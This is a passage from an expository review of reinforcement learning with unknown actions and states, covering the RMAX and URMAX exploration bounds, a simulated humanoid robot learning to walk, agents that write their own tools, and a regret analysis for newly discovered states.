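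Researchers had long used this kind of optimism as a rule of thumb. Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it by proving that in each run of T steps the agent either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of learning something. Assume for simplicity that the agent's estimates for known pairs are exact. Its optimistic model then differs from the true one only by overrating unfamiliar pairs, so the best policy for that model has an expected reward in that model at least as high as the true optimum. As long as the agent meets no unfamiliar pair, it earns the same reward as in its model. If p is the probability of meeting one during the run, the agent's true average reward is therefore at most p × R_max below the value in its model.

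For a chosen margin α, the agent earns within α of the optimum if p is less than α/R_max. Otherwise, it has a chance of at least α/R_max of trying an unfamiliar action. With R_max = 1 and α = 0.1, every run is either within 0.1 of the optimum or has at least a 10 per cent chance of adding to the agent's record. The agent does not know in advance which case applies. Since there are finitely many pairs and each needs only K₁ tries, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn and earns close to the optimum.

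The number of steps T has to be large enough for a good policy's average reward to get close to its long-run value. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) measure this by the mixing time. A policy's mixing time, for a margin ε, is the smallest T such that from any starting state its average reward over T or more steps is within ε of its long-run value. Their example has two states and one action. The first state gives no reward, and at each step the agent has a small chance of moving to the second, which gives a high reward forever. If this chance is 1 per cent, the move takes about 100 steps on average, even for an agent that knows everything about the problem, so it would be unreasonable to expect a learner to be faster. Kearns and Singh therefore compare a learner with policies that have a given mixing time, and allow it a number of steps that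 is polynomial in that time. If the agent does not know the mixing time, it can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The guarantee requires a very large number of tries. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for K₁ includes the term (4NTR_max/ε)³, where N is the number of states. With 10 states, a mixing time of 100, a maximum reward of 1 and a margin of 0.1, this term comes to 64 trillion tries for each action in each state. The figure is a worst-case bound chosen for ease of proof, and Kearns and Singh say they made no serious attempt to make their own bounds small. Later work has improved on these bounds. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares algorithms for discounted problems and lists a bound for RMAX that grows with the square of the number of states, and one for a variant called MoRMax that grows only in proportion to the number of states.

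### What URMAX adds

RMAX assumes that the agent knows all its actions. Halpern and colleagues' version, URMAX, treats the explore action as one more untried action. In the agent's optimistic model, searching leads to the fictitious state and the maximum reward, so the agent has a reason to search. Once it has searched K₀ times in a state, it counts the explore action as known there and sets the action's reward to minus infinity, so it never searches there again.

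RMAX also takes the number of states, the number of actions, the maximum reward and the mixing time as inputs. An agent that is unaware of some of its actions can hardly know how many there are, so URMAX starts with low guesses for all four numbers. It stops a run early if the agent finds more states or actions than it had guessed, or a larger reward. After every run, it raises each guess by one and starts again. Suppose all four true values are 100. Once the guesses reach 100, the agent will very probably compute a near-optimal policy, but it can't tell that the guesses are now right, so it goes on to 101. URMAX never finishes, because the agent never learns for certain that it has found everything. Each new run may bring little reward, so the agent first follows the policy it has just computed for a long time to keep its average reward from falling much.

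The remaining question is how large K₀ must be. Halpern and colleagues define it as the smallest number M for which

D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(1,M) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

The proof that K₀ searches are enough uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). If j actions are missing, the chance that all K₀ searches fail is the product of the factors 1 − D(j,t). Since D(j,t) is at least D(1,t), this is at most the product of the factors 1 − D(1,t), which is at most e raised to minus the sum above. By the definition of K₀, this bound is at most e^(−ln(4N/δ)) = δ/(4N). Even if all N states have undiscovered actions, the chance that the agent finds nothing in at least one of them is therefore at most δ/4. Halpern and colleagues set aside the rest of the failure probability δ for other errors, such as inaccurate estimates of what the actions do.

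If the infinite sum diverges, it eventually passes any target, so K₀ exists for every N and δ, and URMAX learns to act near-optimally. If the sum is finite and every D(1,t) is below 1, no algorithm can learn to do so. Whether the sum diverges therefore determines whether an agent can learn to act near-optimally, except when a search is certain to succeed at some point or when the problem has a single state, in which case the number of missing actions matters. URMAX does not need to know how many states or actions there are, and knowing both numbers would not make learning possible in the impossible cases.

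The calculation shows that K₀ searches will probably reveal at least one new action in a state, but several may be missing. To find them all, the agent has to restart its count of searches after each discovery, and each new count adds another chance of stopping too early. Strictly allowing for up to k missing actions per state would raise the target from ln(4N/δ) to ln(4Nk/δ), a small change for moderate k.

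### How many searches are enough?

Take 10 states and a failure probability of 0.05. The target is ln(4 × 10/0.05) = ln 800, or about 6.68. The number of searches the agent needs in each state depends on how quickly the sum of the discovery probabilities gets there:

| Discovery probability | Sum after T searches | Searches per state (K₀) |
|---|---|---|
| D(1,t) = 0.01 | 0.01T | 669 |
| D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1) | about ln T − 0.42 | about 1,220 |
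| Falls slightly faster than 1/t | about ln(ln T + 1) | about e⁷⁹⁹ |
| D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1)² | never above 0.645 | no number is enough |

The first two rows show that a falling discovery probability need not be a serious obstacle. With D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance of success falls from one in two on the first search to less than one in a thousand on the thousandth, yet the agent needs fewer than twice as many searches as with a constant 1 per cent chance. This formula also arises naturally when an agent has no idea how often its searches succeed and considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After t − 1 failures, such an agent should give the next search a 1/(t + 1) chance of success.

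K₀ can be larger than necessary because the inequality used to derive it is loose when D is large. If D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1), the probability that M searches all fail is exactly 1/(M + 1), which falls to the required δ/4N = 1/800 after 799 searches, about a third fewer than K₀. With a constant probability of 0.01, the exact number is 666, which is close to K₀.

The number of searches an agent needs in each state grows slowly with the number of states. With 10,000 states instead of 10, the target doubles to about 13.6, so an agent with D = 0.01 needs 1,360 searches per state, and it has a thousand times as many states to search.

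In the third row, K₀ has 348 digits. URMAX still succeeds in principle because the sum diverges, but no real agent could wait that long.

### Why logarithmic growth marks the limit

Computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem. For an MDPU, these are the numbers of states and actions, the mixing time, 1/ε and 1/δ. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) summarises earlier results as showing that an agent can learn to act near-optimally in polynomial time if and only if there are constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that the sum of the first T discovery probabilities is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for every T.

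The logarithm appears because the chance of failure shrinks roughly as e raised to minus the sum. If the sum after M searches is m₁ ln M, the chance of failure is about M^(−m₁), so the agent needs about (1/δ)^(1/m₁) searches to bring it down to δ. This number is a fixed power of 1/δ, and with m₁ = 1, halving δ doubles it. If the sum grows only as ln(ln M + 1), the chance of failure is about 1/(ln M + 1), and the agent needs about e^(1/δ − 1) searches. For δ = 0.05 this is e¹⁹, or about 180 million, and for δ = 0.025 it is e³⁹, or almost 90 million billion.

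No algorithm can avoid this growth. Halpern and colleagues show that if no D(1,t) exceeds c, any algorithm that finds a single missing action with probability 1 − δ must keep searching until the sum of the D(1,t) reaches at least c ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − c)), which is nearly ln(1/δ) when c is small. With D = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, every algorithm needs at least 299 searches in the state with the missing action. URMAX uses 669 in the ten-state example, partly because it must allow for failure in any of the ten states.

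A search that takes polynomial time can still be impractical. If D(1,t) = 0.1/t, the sum grows as 0.1 ln T, which satisfies the condition with m₁ = 0.1, but the number of searches grows as the tenth power of 1/δ. In the ten-state example, K₀ is about 6 × 10²⁸. This case is therefore as unusable in practice as the one that needs e⁷⁹⁹ searches, although only this one satisfies the condition.

### Where does D come from?

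URMAX takes D as an input, which Halpern and colleagues consider reasonable when the agent searches at random through a finite space that its designer understands. Their example is a helicopter whose controls have been divided into a finite number of settings. If the agent has yet to find one useful setting among a million and tests settings at random, D(1,t) is one in a million on every search. The sum then diverges, and K₀ for the ten-state problem is about 6.7 million. Rong and colleagues consider a teacher whose demonstrations keep the chance of discovery above some fixed level β, no matter how many attempts have failed. The sum diverges in this case too, and the search is much shorter if β is much larger than the chance of finding a useful action at random.

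These cases are favourable because someone already understands the space of possibilities, or has a teacher who does. An agent that lacks the relevant concept may have no such basis for D, and a wrong estimate can make it stop searching too early. Suppose it believes that each search succeeds with probability 0.01 when the true figure is 0.001. It stops for good after 669 searches, believing that the chance it has missed the action is about 0.1 per cent. The true chance is about 51 per cent.

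The agent also cannot tell from its own failures whether the infinite sum diverges. Suppose D(1,t) is 1/(t + 1) for the first thousand searches and 1/(t + 1)² after that. The sum is then finite, but it would be infinite if D(1,t) remained 1/(t + 1) for ever. The two cases are identical for the first thousand searches, so an agent that has failed a thousand times cannot tell which of the two theorems applies. The difference may matter little here, since by then the chance of having missed the action is already about one in a thousand. For a particular δ, it is more useful to ask whether the sum reaches ln(4N/δ) in the time available. Estimating the chance of novelty from experience is a separate problem that the theorems do not solve.

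The assumption that D never falls as j rises also matters. Halpern and colleagues construct a single-state example in which it fails, with D(j,t) = 1/(t + j), so that each search is less likely to succeed when more actions are missing. The chance that t searches all fail is j/(t + j). If the agent knows that there are at most 10 actions, 190 searches bring its chance of failure down to 10/200, or 5 per cent. If it knows no upper limit, a long run of failures could mean that nothing is left to find or that a great many actions remain. With 9t actions undiscovered, for example, there is a 90 per cent chance that t searches all fail, and the best of those actions might be worth ten times as much as anything the agent has found. Without a known limit on the number of actions, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward in this example, even though the sum of D(1,t) diverges.

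Halpern and colleagues think it would be strange if new actions were harder to discover when more actions remain undiscovered. This seems less strange if the agent doesn't know what kind of device it is dealing with. A cockpit has more useful controls than a toaster, but it also has far more useless combinations of controls, so trying controls at random may be less likely to achieve anything.

### The price of searching

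The rewards R⁺ and R⁻ are part of the model, but as Rong and colleagues note, they play no role in the theorems, because the theorems concern the average reward over a long run. If an agent spends 6,690 steps searching and then acts well for ten million, the search hardly affects its average. Kearns and Singh likewise note that, in learning generally, an agent judged by its average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", but one that discounts later rewards cannot, because the early steps count for most.

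With discounting, whether to search becomes a real decision. Suppose that a known action pays r₁ per step, a missing one pays r₂, searching pays nothing, and each search succeeds with probability p. An agent that searches until it succeeds and then uses the new action does better than one that never searches only if

r₂ × γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) > r₁

With p = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the missing action's reward must be at least slightly more than twice the known action's for the search to be worthwhile. With γ = 0.8, the value used for Coffee-Robot earlier, it must be at least 26 times as large. At this lower discount factor, an agent should not search for the missing action even if it knows that the action exists and gives ten times the reward. URMAX would find the action eventually, but an agent that discounts this heavily would have no reason to run it.

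### Searching without moving, and learning by repetition

In an MDPU, searching never changes the state. This assumption suits a chess player, who changes only the time on the clock by thinking before a move. It is less suitable for a robot that searches by trying out movements, since an attempt may knock over a cup or leave the robot on the floor. The count of K₀ searches applies to a single state, so a robot that moves whenever it searches would have to return to that state hundreds of times. Some movements also can't be reversed. Rong and colleagues, who later applied URMAX to a simulated walking robot, describe some potential actions as destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. If each search had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance of this happening within 669 searches would be about one half.

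Learning what a known action does also requires repetition. The agent must try each action K₁ times in each state, so it has to be able to return to those states. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state where one action is right and any other leads to a second state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, a learner can find out which action is right only by trying the others. If there is no way back, one mistake prevents the agent from using what it has learned. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore regard their results as mainly of interest when the agent can get from any state to any other.

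The formal guarantee still holds when some moves cannot be reversed, but it may then be very weak. RMAX and URMAX both measure a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. If the problem includes a pit with no reward and no exit, every policy has a value of zero by this measure, since the agent might start in the pit. An agent that falls in on its first step therefore counts as near-optimal. Kearns and Singh adopt the same standard for problems of this kind, because a learner that does not know where the pits are cannot be sure of avoiding them.

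Repeating an action also teaches the agent what it needs to know only if every try takes place in the same true state. RMAX and URMAX assume that the agent always recognises the state it is in. In the coin-toss problem, an agent that lacks the variable Z would mark both actions as known after K₁ tries of each and stop experimenting. If it then searched K₀ times for new actions, it would find none, because it already has the two actions it needs and lacks only the variable that determines when to use each.

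## How are unknown actions found in practice?

The theory of MDPUs gives the explore action a probability of success, D(j,t), but does not specify how the search works. Anyone who builds such an agent has to supply a search method and a test for whether a search has succeeded. Rong and colleagues supplied both for a simulated walking robot in a paper first published in 2016. Other agents receive new actions from outside or write them as computer programs.

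### Movements as actions

A robot's joints can take any position within a continuous range, so a finite list of actions can only approximate what the robot can do. Rong and colleagues begin with basic actions, each a list of target positions, one per joint. An action is a path of basic actions over time. In table tennis, for example, a robotic arm might push the racket forward with a fixed force and stop pushing when the racket is close to the ball. The reward depends on the whole path of states the robot passes through, not just the final one.

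To make the problem finite, Rong and colleagues divide each joint's range into a few values and divide time into short slices during which the targets stay constant. With b basic actions and at most m slices, there are b + b² + … + b^m potential actions. They then consider a sequence of levels, each with a finer division than the last. A coarse division is enough for steering a car round a gentle bend, but drifting round a sharp one requires turning the wheel at precise moments, which only a fine division of time can represent. The designer usually doesn't know in advance which level a problem needs.

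The approach assumes continuity, meaning that similar movements from similar states have similar rewards and similar probabilities of each result. For any chosen margin, the best policy at some level then comes within that margin of the best continuous policy.

Most potential actions are useless. For example, nearly everything a robotic helicopter could do with its controls would make it crash. Rong and colleagues call an action useful in a state if it changes the state without destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. The robot is aware of an action if it has identified the action as potentially useful, either because a programmer supplied it or because the robot has simulated it. A humanoid robot that has a few walking actions but has never tried or simulated running is unaware of running. Each level gives an MDPU whose actions are the useful movements, and exploring means testing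 a potential action.

### Brute force and guided search

A robot that searches by brute force finds all the useful actions at a level, because it tests every potential action and there are finitely many. Rong and colleagues prove that it can then learn a policy within any margin α of the best continuous policy, with any chosen probability below one. This takes time polynomial in the number of potential actions at level l, among other quantities, where l is the first level whose best policy is within α/2 of the continuous optimum. The other half of the margin allows for errors in learning at that level.

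The robot does not know l, so it raises the level along with URMAX's other guesses. It starts at level 1 with guesses of 1, then tries level 2 with guesses of 1 and level 1 with guesses of 2, and so on, eventually trying every combination.

A time that is polynomial in the number of potential actions can still be impractically long, because that number grows quickly. With 64 basic actions, each extra time slice multiplies it by about 64. Rong and colleagues therefore also prove a result for a robot with a teacher, whose help keeps D(1,t) at or above some constant β. If the same β holds at every level, the time depends on the number of useful actions and on 1/β, not on the number of potential actions.

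Random testing does not meet this condition because its D(1,t) shrinks as the number of potential actions grows from level to level. A teacher helps only by keeping the chance of success from falling as the designer divides the movements more finely.

Rong and colleagues use the example of a method that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2005, in which a human pilot demonstrates how to fly a helicopter. Rong and colleagues argue that the method's assumptions imply a suitable β, provided that a useful action is a flight nearly as good as the demonstration. To get this result, they count a batch of rounds of the learning procedure as one explore action, so a single explore action in the theory can be a long course of training in practice.

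### A robot learns to walk

The experiment used a simulation of DARwIn-OP, a commercial humanoid robot about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. The robot started at the centre of a circular arena with a radius of five metres, and its reward for each action was how much farther it moved from the centre. Any way of reaching the edge counted as walking. At the start, the robot's only known action was to return slowly to a sitting position.

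Each action lasted about half a second and was divided into four slices. Only six joints varied (the upper leg, lower leg and ankle on each side), and the other 14 were fixed. At level 2, each of the six joints had two possible values, which gives 2⁶ = 64 basic actions for each slice and 64⁴ potential actions over the four slices. At level 3, each had three values. A movement was useful if the robot moved without falling over.

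In a third condition, a human expert gave the robot hints before it started: the directions in which some joints move in a human-like walk, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested ten values for each ankle, because the exact ankle position often determines whether the robot falls. Rong and colleagues ran each condition once, for 24 hours.

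| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per ankle joint | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Potential actions | 16,777,216 | 282,429,536,481 | 6,553,600,000,000 |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average reward (metres per action) | 0.0435 | 0.0676 | 0.0837 |

Across the three runs, the robot found more than 15 gaits that took it to the edge without a fall, and in the best of them it walked backwards. Rong and colleagues also tried two simpler methods for 24 hours each. With random sequences of actions, the robot found no stable gait and always fell within 0.342 metres. A method that looked for useful actions and then repeated each one found one stable gait, but at its speed of 0.0058 metres per second the robot needs about 14 minutes to reach the edge. Since this method also searched for useful actions, much of URMAX's advantage probably came from learning how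 to combine them.

The paper's text and table disagree in two places. According to the text, the number of useful actions found increases as the discretisation gets finer, but the table shows it falling from 131 at level 2 to 89 at level 3. Only the best reward increased. With one run per condition, we cannot tell whether either change is typical.

The text also gives the best gait's speed as 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of this robot's highest known speed of 0.341. The table gives 0.0837 metres per action, which at about half a second per action is roughly 0.17 metres per second, or half the record. Perhaps someone copied the per-action figure as a per-second figure, but the unit in the table could equally be wrong.

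The effect of the hints is hard to isolate because the run with hints also used finer control of the ankles. In that run, the robot found twice as many useful actions as in the level 3 run, in a space 23 times as large. The hints may explain the increase, or finer ankle control may make more movements stable. Rong and colleagues also report that bad hints made the robot do worse than brute force, but they give no figures.

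The experiment also did not measure the discovery rate. For random testing, Rong and colleagues set the chance of success equal to the number of useful actions divided by the number of potential actions, but they know only the number of potential actions. The robot found a useful action every 11 minutes on average at level 2 and every 16 minutes at level 3, but these times include everything else it did, and they do not report how many movements it tested.

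A day's search is also far too short for the guarantee to apply. Suppose one useful action is still missing at level 2. With a failure probability of 0.05, the formula for K₀ from the previous section requires about 155 million random tests in each of the 130 states listed in the table. At half a second per test, that is about two and a half years of simulated movement per state. At level 3, testing every potential action once from a single state would take about 4,500 years. The experiment shows that a robot can find enough useful movements to walk, but not that it can learn to walk nearly as well as possible.

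Rong and colleagues point out that genetic algorithms, which engineers had already applied to walking robots, can count as a special case of the explore action. Such an algorithm keeps the most successful gaits and recombines or alters them to produce new ones. Each success makes the algorithm more likely to generate similar movements, whereas random testing does not use earlier results.

### New actions from outside

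In some problems the agent cannot search for new actions, because someone else creates them. A system that recommends video tutorials, for example, gets new options when people make new tutorials. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) models this as an MDP whose set of actions grows. Before episode τ, a new batch of actions arrives with probability F(τ), which the agent does not know. The model has no explore action, so the agent never has to decide whether searching is worthwhile. Its task is to make good use of each batch quickly.

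Past experience helps only if new actions resemble old ones. Chandak and colleagues assume that every action a has a hidden description e, a list of numbers, and that actions with similar descriptions have similar effects:

‖P(· | s, e₁) − P(· | s, e₂)‖ ≤ ρ‖e₁ − e₂‖

Here ρ limits how fast the effects can change as the description changes. If every possible action lies within a distance ε of some available one, the agent loses at most

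γρεR_max / (1 − γ)²

by not having the rest. With γ = 0.8 and both ρ and R_max equal to 1, a gap of 0.1 can cost at most 2, on a scale where values run from −5 to 5. Halving the gap halves the bound. Chandak and colleagues define ε by the distances between available actions only, but the bound needs the wider definition given here. Two available actions can be almost identical while a much better one is far from both.

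They also prove that the loss shrinks to zero as batches keep arriving, provided that new actions can come from every part of the space. This resembles the condition for URMAX. If the sum F(1) + F(2) + … is finite, then with probability one only finitely many batches arrive, and the loss may never reach zero.

The LAICA algorithm splits the policy into two parts. One part chooses what kind of effect to aim for, and the other picks the available action that comes closest. When a batch of new actions arrives, the agent first learns what they do by predicting which action caused each observed change of state. This step requires no rewards, and the part of the policy that chooses effects carries over unchanged until the agent improves it further.

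Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 possible movements and on two simulated recommendation problems built from real click records, one with 1,498 tutorials and the other with 1,843 software tools. In each test they divided the actions at random into five batches and released the batches one at a time. The better version of LAICA did almost twice as well as either an agent that started learning from scratch after each change or one that added new parameters to its old policy. Because they set the rate at which new actions appeared, the tests could not measure how quickly an agent discovers actions. The random division also made the batches similar to one another, which suits LAICA. Chandak and colleagues do not expect it to work well when new actions are unrelated to old ones, as with a completely new category of product.

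An agent can also ask people for new actions. Chandak and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Mandel and colleagues that does this. To save human effort, the system asks in the states where a new action is most likely to improve its results. In this case, asking is the explore action, and the discovery rate depends on the people who answer.

### Agents that write their own tools

Software agents built on large language models can extend their lists of actions by writing programs. Most such agents still have a fixed set of tools or none, according to *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026). The paper presents a system that writes, checks and stores its own tools. *SoK* (2026) calls such a stored procedure a skill and defines it as a reusable module that packages a sequence of actions.

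The closest match to the explore action is in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026). At each step, the agent can reason, use a tool or request a new one. As in an MDPU, it therefore chooses between searching for a new action and taking an ordinary one. A request starts a loop that writes and revises code for the tool, and a separate process later merges similar tools and discards others.

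Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, come closest to measuring a discovery rate. Their agent starts with no tools. For each question, one component searches the library for suitable tools and, if it finds a gap, has another write the missing tool in Python. The agent can also request a tool partway through a question. Over the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it created 97 tools, or about four per hundred questions. It scored 48.0 per cent, compared with 45.8 for the underlying model.

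When the agent kept these tools and moved on to four other tests, it created 23, 8, 0 and 0 new ones, compared with 34, 18, 13 and 16 when it started from nothing. Li, Yang and colleagues also propose a measure of how far the library has converged, which they compare to the loss in neural network training.

These counts are not values of D(j,t), which assumes that something is missing. The agent searches only when it notices a gap, so a count of zero could mean that the library was complete or that the agent failed to notice a missing tool. On the two tests where it created no tools, it got about 20 and 39 per cent of the answers wrong, but the counts do not show whether missing tools caused the errors. Tool creation can also pick up again after a lull, as it suddenly did late in Humanity's Last Exam, when the questions turned from mathematics towards social science.

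Few other projects report even this much. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, notes that researchers seldom publish how many skills an agent adds, revises or removes per task. To estimate D, researchers would also have to count failed attempts.

Proposed actions can fail often. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a general description of what was needed and asked them to build the tools. Even the strongest models had trouble producing a working tool in one attempt. An agent can learn from such failures. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a limited budget for improvement. It records why proposals failed and blocks repeats of them, just as the search for the phone's power button never checks the same spot twice.

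The agent also needs a way to test whether a new skill is useful. For the walking robot, the test was whether it fell over. A program that runs without errors may still be useless, so several systems add a separate check before they store a skill. Li's survey reports that in one such system, CoEvoSkills, removing the check cut the share of tasks completed from 71.1 to 41.1 per cent. In another, SkillWeaver, an agent that skipped practice and checking did worse on the hardest web tasks than one with no skills.

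In an MDP, a new action cannot lower the best achievable reward, because the agent can ignore it. But a language-model agent has to choose from its library of skills and may choose badly. Li finds that choosing from an unsorted list often gets harder once the list holds somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills. On SkillFlow-Bench, a set of 166 tasks on which agents write and revise skills as they work, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.65 to 71.08 per cent. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.60 points despite using skills about two-thirds of the time, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6.02 points.

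### Is searching a known space unawareness?

The walking robot can represent every potential action at a given level as a list of 24 target positions, six for each of four time slices. It could assign each action a probability of being useful. If being unaware means having no representation of a possibility, the robot is aware of all 282 billion movements and is only uncertain which ones work.

Halpern and colleagues anticipate this objection. A mathematician looking for a proof probably does not see herself as searching a space of English texts, even if English can in principle describe every proof technique. She is like the video-game player who thinks only of arrow keys. For robots, they suggest treating the designer as the one who is unaware. A designer can list a humanoid robot's joints and their ranges with no idea which movements would carry it over uneven rocks. Rong and colleagues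 add that the model fits several interpretations of unawareness and that they chose theirs for robotics.

This answer is reasonable for the theorems, since they depend only on D, not on what the agent can represent. It also fits Steele and Stefánsson's broader definition, because the robot cannot take an untested movement into account without further search. The two kinds of ignorance still differ in practice. A designer who knows the space can calculate D, as in the helicopter example, but searching that space will never reveal an action outside it.

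In the walking experiment, for example, no search at level 2 or 3 could have found a gait that swings the arms, because 14 joints had only one value each. In the theory, finer levels would eventually include arm movements, but no level adds a joint that the designer left out of the description.

An agent that writes programs searches a far larger space, but its skills are still combinations of operations already available on its computer. Coffee-Robot could store any sequence of moving, buying and delivering as a new skill and still get wet, because none of these sequences gets it an umbrella. Someone would have to add an action for getting one, as people add new tutorials in Chandak and colleagues' problem.

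## What should an agent do in a state it did not know existed?

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is when an agent reaches a state it did not know existed. In 2010, Halpern and colleagues considered it a minor problem as long as the agent knows its actions. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, de Carvalho, Yang and He called the same situation "completely untouched in the literature of reinforcement learning" and presented what they describe as the first mathematical model of it.

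### Was there no earlier model?

The claim to be first is hard to accept, because an MDPU already allows for states that the agent does not know at the start. The guarantee for URMAX holds even if the agent starts out not knowing most of the states.

Innes and Lascarides went further in 2019, with an agent that can discover new variables as well as new actions. The phrase "unknown unknowns" had also appeared in this field, in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The paper defines an agent that considers a set of possible world models and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. This agent doesn't add states to a list, but it is a formal reinforcement learner meant for failures that nobody could specify in advance. Zhu and colleagues cite none of these works.

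The guarantee for URMAX concerns the agent's long-run average reward, so it doesn't depend on what the agent first assumes about a new state. Zhu and colleagues' contribution is narrower than they claim, but they do propose a specific value for a new state and bound the total reward the agent loses while learning.

### How the set of known states grows

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the agent acts for T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state. The set of actions is fixed and known, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than H. They call the states the agent knows its aware domain.

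For each known state, the agent keeps an upper estimate of its value, which is meant never to fall below the true value. It keeps an ordinary estimate and an upper estimate for each action in that state. These estimates are separate for each step of the episode, because a state is worth less when fewer steps remain. An episode then works as follows:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate. In an unknown state, it takes the action whose ordinary estimate is highest on average over the known states.
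2. When the episode ends, the agent adds every new state it visited to the aware domain.
3. It gives each new state the average of the upper estimates of the states it already knew, and fills in the estimates for actions by similar averages.
4. It updates its estimates for the states and actions it has just tried.

The last step adapts UCBMQ, an algorithm Ménard and colleagues published in 2021. The agent estimates an action's value by averaging, over all the times it has tried the action, the reward plus the upper estimate of the state that followed. A correction term, the "momentum" in the algorithm's name, offsets the influence of old upper estimates that were too high. The agent then adds a bonus, which shrinks as it repeats the action, to get the action's upper estimate. The state's upper estimate becomes the highest of its actions' upper estimates, unless that would raise it.

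Suppose an agent knows three states, with upper estimates of 2, 4 and 6. In one of them it tries an action for the first time, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a fourth state it has never seen. After the episode, the new state gets an upper estimate of (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, and the estimate for the action that led there is 1 + 4 = 5. If the new state is worth only 1, further visits will gradually lower its estimate. But the algorithm never raises an upper estimate, so the estimate would stay at 4 or below even if the state were worth 9.

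Starting the new state at the average means assuming that it is typical of the old ones, although Zhu and colleagues call this value noninformative and choose it to reflect the agent's complete lack of knowledge. The average also depends on how the agent divides up what it knows. If the agent's model split the state worth 6 into a weekday state and a weekend state with the same rewards, the values would be 2, 4, 6 and 6, and the new state would start at 4.5 instead of 4.

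### The homeland condition

The proof assumes what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, named after the example of a spacecraft that explores its home planet before leaving it. The condition is that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average true value of the known states. The same must hold for the value of each action, and at every stage of learning.

Suppose the three known states are really worth 1, 3 and 5, so that each upper estimate is too high by 1. Their average true value is 3, and the homeland condition says that the new state is worth at most 3. Its upper estimate of 4 is therefore high enough. In general,

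average upper estimate of known states ≥ average true value of known states ≥ true value of the new state

The first inequality holds because the upper estimates of known states are at least as high as their true values. The second is the homeland condition. Without it, the new state's upper estimate could be below its true value. The proof would then fail, because it measures the agent's loss by comparing the reward the agent earns with an upper estimate of the best it could have earned.

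The condition can become stricter as the agent learns. Suppose the known states have true values of 2, 4 and 6, and two unknown states have true values of 1 and 3.5. Both unknown states are below the known states' average of 4. After the agent discovers the state worth 1, the average drops to 3.25, and the remaining unknown state breaks the condition because its value is now above the average. Whether the condition holds can therefore depend on the order in which the agent discovers states.

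Zhu and colleagues defend the condition by describing exploration of a little-known environment as high-risk and high-gain. The condition fits the high risk better than the high gain, because it makes it unlikely that any place a spacecraft discovers will be better than an average one at home. The spacecraft may still benefit from a new planet if it cannot reach the best places at home.

They also show that, under the homeland condition, discovering a new state never increases the agent's confidence, measured by how close its upper estimates are to the true values. This is because the new state's error is always at least as large as the previous average error. In the example with true values of 1, 3 and 5, the average error is 1. If the new state is really worth 2, its estimate of 4 is off by 2, and the average error rises to 1.25. The agent could not calculate this measure itself, since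 it would need the true values.

### When the new state is very good or very bad

Suppose the homeland condition fails, and an agent can choose between an action that leads to a known state worth 6 and one that leads to the new state, which is worth 9 but has an upper estimate of 4. While the bonus for the second action is large, the agent may keep trying it. Once both bonuses are small, the agent compares 6 with 4 and chooses the known state from then on. It then loses 3 in every episode, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This can happen even if the agent has learned exactly what to do in the new state, because the limit applies to the state's value and not to the estimates for actions within it.

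An excellent state that the agent never visits would cause a similar loss, but Zhu and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that every action, in every state, has at least a certain small probability of leading to every other state. The agent therefore finds new states by chance, however it behaves. For episodes of 10 steps, a million episodes and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the minimum probability is about 0.04 per cent per step. The agent takes 10,000 steps in the first thousand episodes, so its chance of missing any given state in that time is at most about 1.7 per cent.

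Few realistic problems meet this assumption. In Coffee-Robot, for example, delivering coffee cannot give the robot an umbrella. The proof also has a small gap. It limits the chance of missing one particular state, but Zhu and colleagues use it to draw a conclusion about all of them. With 99 unknown states, a 1.7 per cent chance of missing each one doesn't guarantee that the agent finds them all. A slightly higher minimum probability would fix this.

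A catastrophic state can do little harm in this model. The lowest possible value is zero, and the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, so it can lose at most 10 in an episode of 10 steps. The model therefore excludes the cases that make unknown states frightening, such as a crash that ends all further learning. The rule for choosing an action on first arrival also looks unsafe outside the model. Zhu and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as an application. If keeping its speed has worked well on average in the situations a car knows, a car following the rule will also keep its speed in one it has never met, such as a flooded road. A bound on total reward does not address whether it would be safer to slow down.

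### What the regret bound guarantees

The regret of a learning agent is the total reward it loses, over all its episodes, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. If S is the number of states and A the number of actions, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

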